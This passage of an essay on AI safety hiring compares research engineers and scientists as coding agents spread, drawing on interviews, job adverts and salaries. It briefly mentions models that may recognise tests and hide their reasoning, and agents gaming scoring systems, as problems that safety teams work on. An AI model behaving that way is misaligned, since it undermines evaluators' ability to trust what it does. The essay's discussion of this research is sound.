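| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
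| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at the large companies had a backlog of experiments to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also set a very high bar for software skill, because many developers would have struggled to work in their very large codebases. Small organisations usually existed to pursue one founder's idea, so they had little need for a second person with a grand vision. Academics rated connectors more highly than the companies did.

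Even then, employers were not mainly short of pure engineers. Small organisations ranked machine-learning engineers below iterators, who could also decide what to try next. Demand for connectors was weak, but not necessarily because employers placed little value on ideas. Most organisations would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of good ideas. They were wary of newcomers, whose ideas were hard to judge without weeks of conversation with several experts.

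Iterators were much easier to recognise. If two applicants scored the same on a programming test, yams and colleagues advised treating the one who finished sooner as the better iterator. That advice no longer works well, because an AI agent can now finish such a test for either applicant.

### Forecasts from late 2025 and early 2026

When MATS Research repeated the exercise in late 2025, technical teams still mostly wanted iterators, but a majority expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. The report's author added, in reply to a reader's comment, that labs were now looking for a mixture of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with "extreme research taste".

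Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made a different forecast in a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He expected amplifiers to become the most wanted type within a year or two. He argued that agents would lower the minimum technical skill needed to contribute, so teams would run short of people who could manage other people and agents. He agreed that employers still mainly hired iterators. He thought connectors were rarely hired because the good ones already lead organisations.

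In both forecasts routine implementation loses value, but they differ on what gains value. Connectors mainly contribute research judgment, while amplifiers mainly contribute management. The argument's four premises leave out management, which is neither engineering skill nor research judgment. There is some reason to think management is scarce. MATS Research found that organisations couldn't take on more junior researchers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that one person there had 18 direct reports.

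The reliability of such forecasts is unclear. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 disagreed about which needs would grow. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the newer report's author said that MATS had not formally checked, but suggested that such predictions tend to get the general direction right. The newer report also summarizes impressions from 23 conversations, with no count of how many employers held each view.

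In the interviews, employers said they had already seen senior engineers get much more out of agents than junior ones did. Senior engineers noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it what to change, while junior engineers often accepted the code and ended up with tangled code that somebody had to rewrite. MATS Research concludes that agents may make "engineering taste" more valuable, and employers who want more of it are still looking for engineers.

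### What job advertisements ask for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, advertises the two roles as one job. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, with a closing date in June 2026, is for a team that studies whether people can still trust evaluations of models that may recognise a test and hide their reasoning. Applicants say which role they lean towards, and the institute welcomes people anywhere between the two.

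Other employers draw the line between engineers and scientists differently. Anthropic advertises separate roles for its interpretability team in *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Interpretability*. Google DeepMind uses the engineer's title for a job that is largely research in *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026). OpenAI uses a single title in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026).

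| Employer | Engineer | Scientist | Directing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Builds tools and infrastructure for the whole team. Needs production-quality Python and experience with language models at scale | Proposes and designs experiments, analyses them and writes them up. Needs experience of research code, and research taste | Required for both |
| Anthropic, interpretability | Builds training systems, research tools and systems for running models. Needs at least five years in software but no research experience | Develops methods, designs and runs experiments, and builds infrastructure. Needs a research record and Python | Not mentioned |
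| Google DeepMind, alignment | Researches alignment methods and puts safeguards into production. Needs three years in software, machine-learning engineering or research | Same advertisement | Not mentioned, but the team allows agents in engineering interviews |
| OpenAI, alignment | One title for both. Needs strong engineering and a sense of which experiments will be informative | Same advertisement | Not mentioned as a skill |

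The AI Security Institute comes closest to treating directing agents as a separate skill. All applicants must be able to build, supervise and orchestrate agents while checking the quality of the agents' work. The institute asks only scientists for research taste, which it describes as choosing important and productive directions and avoiding dead ends. It still expects scientists to have written code for machine-learning experiments.

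Google DeepMind's alignment team goes further in changing what counts as engineering skill. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, team members Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that a researcher there has to be "a fairly skilled engineer", but that they mostly care how productive an applicant will be with strong coding agents. They expect most people who decline to use agents in an engineering interview to fail it. An applicant who writes slow, clumsy code by hand might now pass if they can get good work out of an agent.

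Advertised pay shows no sign that employers have begun to value engineers less than scientists. Anthropic lists the same range, $315,000 to $560,000, for research engineers and research scientists in interpretability. The AI Security Institute expects to appoint either kind of applicant at the same grade. Actual pay could still differ within ranges this wide, but an employer that thought engineers were worth much less would have little reason to offer them the same range.

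#### Old wording

Employers don't always update an advertisement when the work changes. In 2024, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, someone who could describe themselves "as both a scientist and an engineer", and it later added "Scientist" to the title. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), published at the end of June, has almost the same text as that retitled version. Its sample projects still include writing scripts that produce evaluation questions, and it doesn't mention coding agents as a tool, although Claude was already writing most of the company's production code by then.

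The top of the salary range rose from $340,000 to $500,000, so Anthropic was willing to pay more for what it still described as the same job. The missing reference to agents is probably weak evidence of how the team works.

### Three ways the roles could change

The two roles could merge. Engineers could instead leave individual experiments to agents and work on the systems that all experiments share. Or scientists with little engineering skill could gain the most, because agents would do the engineering for them. Each outcome would affect the value of engineering skill differently.

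#### One role

The argument for merging the two roles is that handing work over takes time and effort. A scientist who gives an experiment to an engineer has to explain it, wait, and explain it again when something unexpected happens. If an AI agent can build the experiment from the same explanation in an hour, handing it to an engineer may no longer be worthwhile. An engineer who uses agents also has time to choose questions and interpret results.

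Employers are merging the titles. METR says in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it is combining applications for its engineers, scientists and research stream leaders into one role. Farquhar and Shah also think of their posts as "member of technical staff", though they expect some people to lean towards engineering and others towards science. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for labs, recruits scientists and engineers through a joint post.

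Anthropic states on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering". Engineers have co-authored all of Anthropic's papers, often as first author. About half of the technical staff had not worked in machine learning before they joined. But the company advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in those interviews. It therefore still tests the two groups differently, even if their work overlaps once they join.

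Whether agents caused the merging is much less clear. Jones described the same overlap at Anthropic in 2021, and in 2024 the company was looking for someone who was both a scientist and an engineer. An employer may also merge two titles just to avoid handling duplicate applications from the same person.

A merged role doesn't imply that engineering has become less important. According to a summary on the jobs site Hirebase, METR wants people in its research role to have two to ten years of research experience, skill in managing research, and software engineering experience. Coding skill is still required for this job, though it might no longer be enough on its own.

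#### Engineers on shared systems

The engineer and scientist roles on Anthropic's interpretability team have become more distinct. In the 2024 advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the duties were to develop methods for understanding models, design and run experiments, and build infrastructure. The advertisement for scientists on the team describes those duties in almost the same words. In a later version of the engineer advertisement, the engineer no longer develops methods but still implements and analyses experiments, and needs some experience of AI research.

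By March 2026, the engineer role no longer required research experience or listed running experiments as a duty. The engineer now builds the systems and tools that other people use to run experiments, and helps turn the team's methods into reliable safety audits. Anthropic explains that "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck" as the research has matured.

The team has since begun a separate infrastructure effort. Anthropic's job listing *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* is for one of the effort's first hires, who will work on security, privacy, managing data and chips, and tools for researchers, including tools for working with agents. The company says every hour of friction this person removes is multiplied across the organisation.

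Agents increase that multiplier. If a fault in a shared system adds ten minutes to every experiment, a team that runs 50 experiments a week loses about eight hours, and a team that runs 400 loses about 67. An engineer who fixes the fault saves the second team eight times as much time. Some of that time belongs to agents rather than people, and an idle agent costs little, but chips may also be sitting idle.

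Other alignment employers recruit engineers to work on shared systems. Alongside its merged research role, METR has advertised for an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud infrastructure to support its evaluations. Apollo Research hires software engineers to work on its internal tools, which it says have "dramatically accelerated" its evaluation work. At Anthropic, research engineers lead the design of its model evaluation platform, and the evaluation results influence its training decisions.

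Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Research Infrastructure* (2026) lists a salary range of $405,000 to $625,000, compared with $350,000 to $500,000 for the combined alignment post. Seniority may explain the gap, because the infrastructure post calls for someone who can lead projects lasting several months and make decisions that other engineers build on. The interpretability team's infrastructure post, by contrast, has a top salary of $485,000, which is lower than the top salary for the team's researchers.

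Agents may not be the reason for this change. Interpretability researchers now study much larger models and contribute to audits with deadlines, so they would have needed better infrastructure even without agents. The change also offers little to junior engineers whose main skill is implementing other people's plans, since nearly all of these jobs require years of experience with large systems.

#### Scientists who are weak engineers

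Agents could most help people who have good research ideas but used to struggle to carry them out. Suppose two scientists each spend two weeks per project choosing a question and interpreting the result. One is a strong engineer and needs two more weeks to build and run the experiment, while the other needs eight. In a 50-week working year, the first finishes 12.5 projects and the second finishes 5.

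Now suppose agents cut implementation to half a week for the strong engineer and one week for the weak one. The strong engineer then finishes 20 projects, 60% more than before, and the weak one finishes about 17, more than three times as many as before.

The strong engineer is still ahead, though, and silent errors could widen the gap. If 40% of the agents' experiments contain an error that only the strong engineer notices and corrects, the weak engineer gets ten sound results a year, twice as many as before, but also nearly seven false ones. Whether the team is better off depends on whether a colleague catches the false results.

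The evidence for this outcome is mostly predictions. For example, Kidd expects agents to lower the technical minimum, and employers expect connectors to become more valuable. Anthropic's study of Claude Code users is also encouraging, because it found that knowing the task mattered much more than having a software job.

Current job advertisements still ask for engineering skill. Anthropic tells applicants for its interpretability scientist post that every team member writes code. OpenAI wants people who can turn a vague research idea into reliable experiments, training pipelines and systems that users rely on. None of the employers compared here offers an experimental research post to people without engineering skill. That could change as agents improve and old advertisements disappear, but so far agents seem to have reduced how much code scientists must write by hand, not their need to understand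 it.

#### Merging and splitting at once

METR and Apollo Research have both merged their researchers' titles and hired separate engineers for shared systems. These changes are consistent because the title "research engineer" covered two different jobs. One was mainly building experiments for a single scientist, which the scientist can now do with agents or the engineer can extend into research. The other was keeping a hundred people's experiments running.

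If this pattern spreads, whether research engineers are becoming less valuable will depend on their role. People in the merged role will need more research judgment than many engineers have had to show, while people working on shared systems will be able to specialise in engineering more than before.

### How the balance differs by kind of work

#### Interpretability on large models

Engineering skill probably keeps the most value in interpretability research on large models. Researchers have to record a model's internal activity, which can fill petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of storage. They also change that activity while the model is producing an answer, which ordinary software for running models isn't built to allow. Some of their methods involve training additional models across thousands of chips.

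An agent can write much of this code, but the hard decisions are about how the parts fit together, and a poor choice can slow every researcher on the team. In small-scale interpretability, a student who studies a toy model on one chip has no such systems to maintain, and agents can do most of the building.

#### Evaluations

Engineering and judgment are unusually hard to separate in evaluations, because the engineers see so much of what models do. Apollo Research's evaluation engineers test new models every couple of weeks, and Apollo promises them an intuition for how different models behave "that almost no one else has". Its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* describes an ideal candidate who loves testing models rigorously and enjoys automating the process. If automation goes so far that nobody reads the results, engineers will lose the part of the job that builds intuition.

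A related job at Apollo Research, on monitoring AI systems, is one of the few that list experience with coding agents as a main requirement. According to the summary on Hirebase, applicants need strong experience with these agents, two years of empirical research and the ability to work independently on open-ended problems. Someone with that profile would direct experiments more than build them.

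#### Training experiments

In training experiments, the balance between engineering skill and research judgment depends on whether the result has to work in a product. The automated researchers of August 2026 could build and run hundreds of small training experiments by themselves. In such experiments, the engineer's contribution shifts towards building a scoring system that they can't game.

Putting a method into a commercial model takes much more engineering. MATS Research found that frontier companies treat this as a separate job from safety research. A change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. The work requires senior software skills, and people outside the companies have no way to practise it, so the companies largely fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

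Demand for such engineers may grow. Farquhar and Shah expect their team to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice, and they think the company will soon depend for safety on its control measures (safeguards against AI systems that may be misaligned). A team that spends more time on deployment will need more engineering skill, even if agents write nearly all the code.

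#### Conceptual work

Conceptual researchers try to work out what could go wrong with future AI systems and which experiments would provide evidence about it. Their work has never depended much on implementation. According to the 2024 interviews, connectors develop their skill by reading widely and arguing with other researchers, and even a good connector may take a long time to produce anything useful.

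Agents therefore can't save theorists much time, but they may let theorists test more of the ideas that would otherwise remain arguments. Farquhar and Shah say that conceptual arguments about future AI drive much of their team's research, yet they recruit for it through the same general role and expect their researchers to be fairly skilled engineers. A theorist who joined the team would have to turn some of those arguments into experiments.
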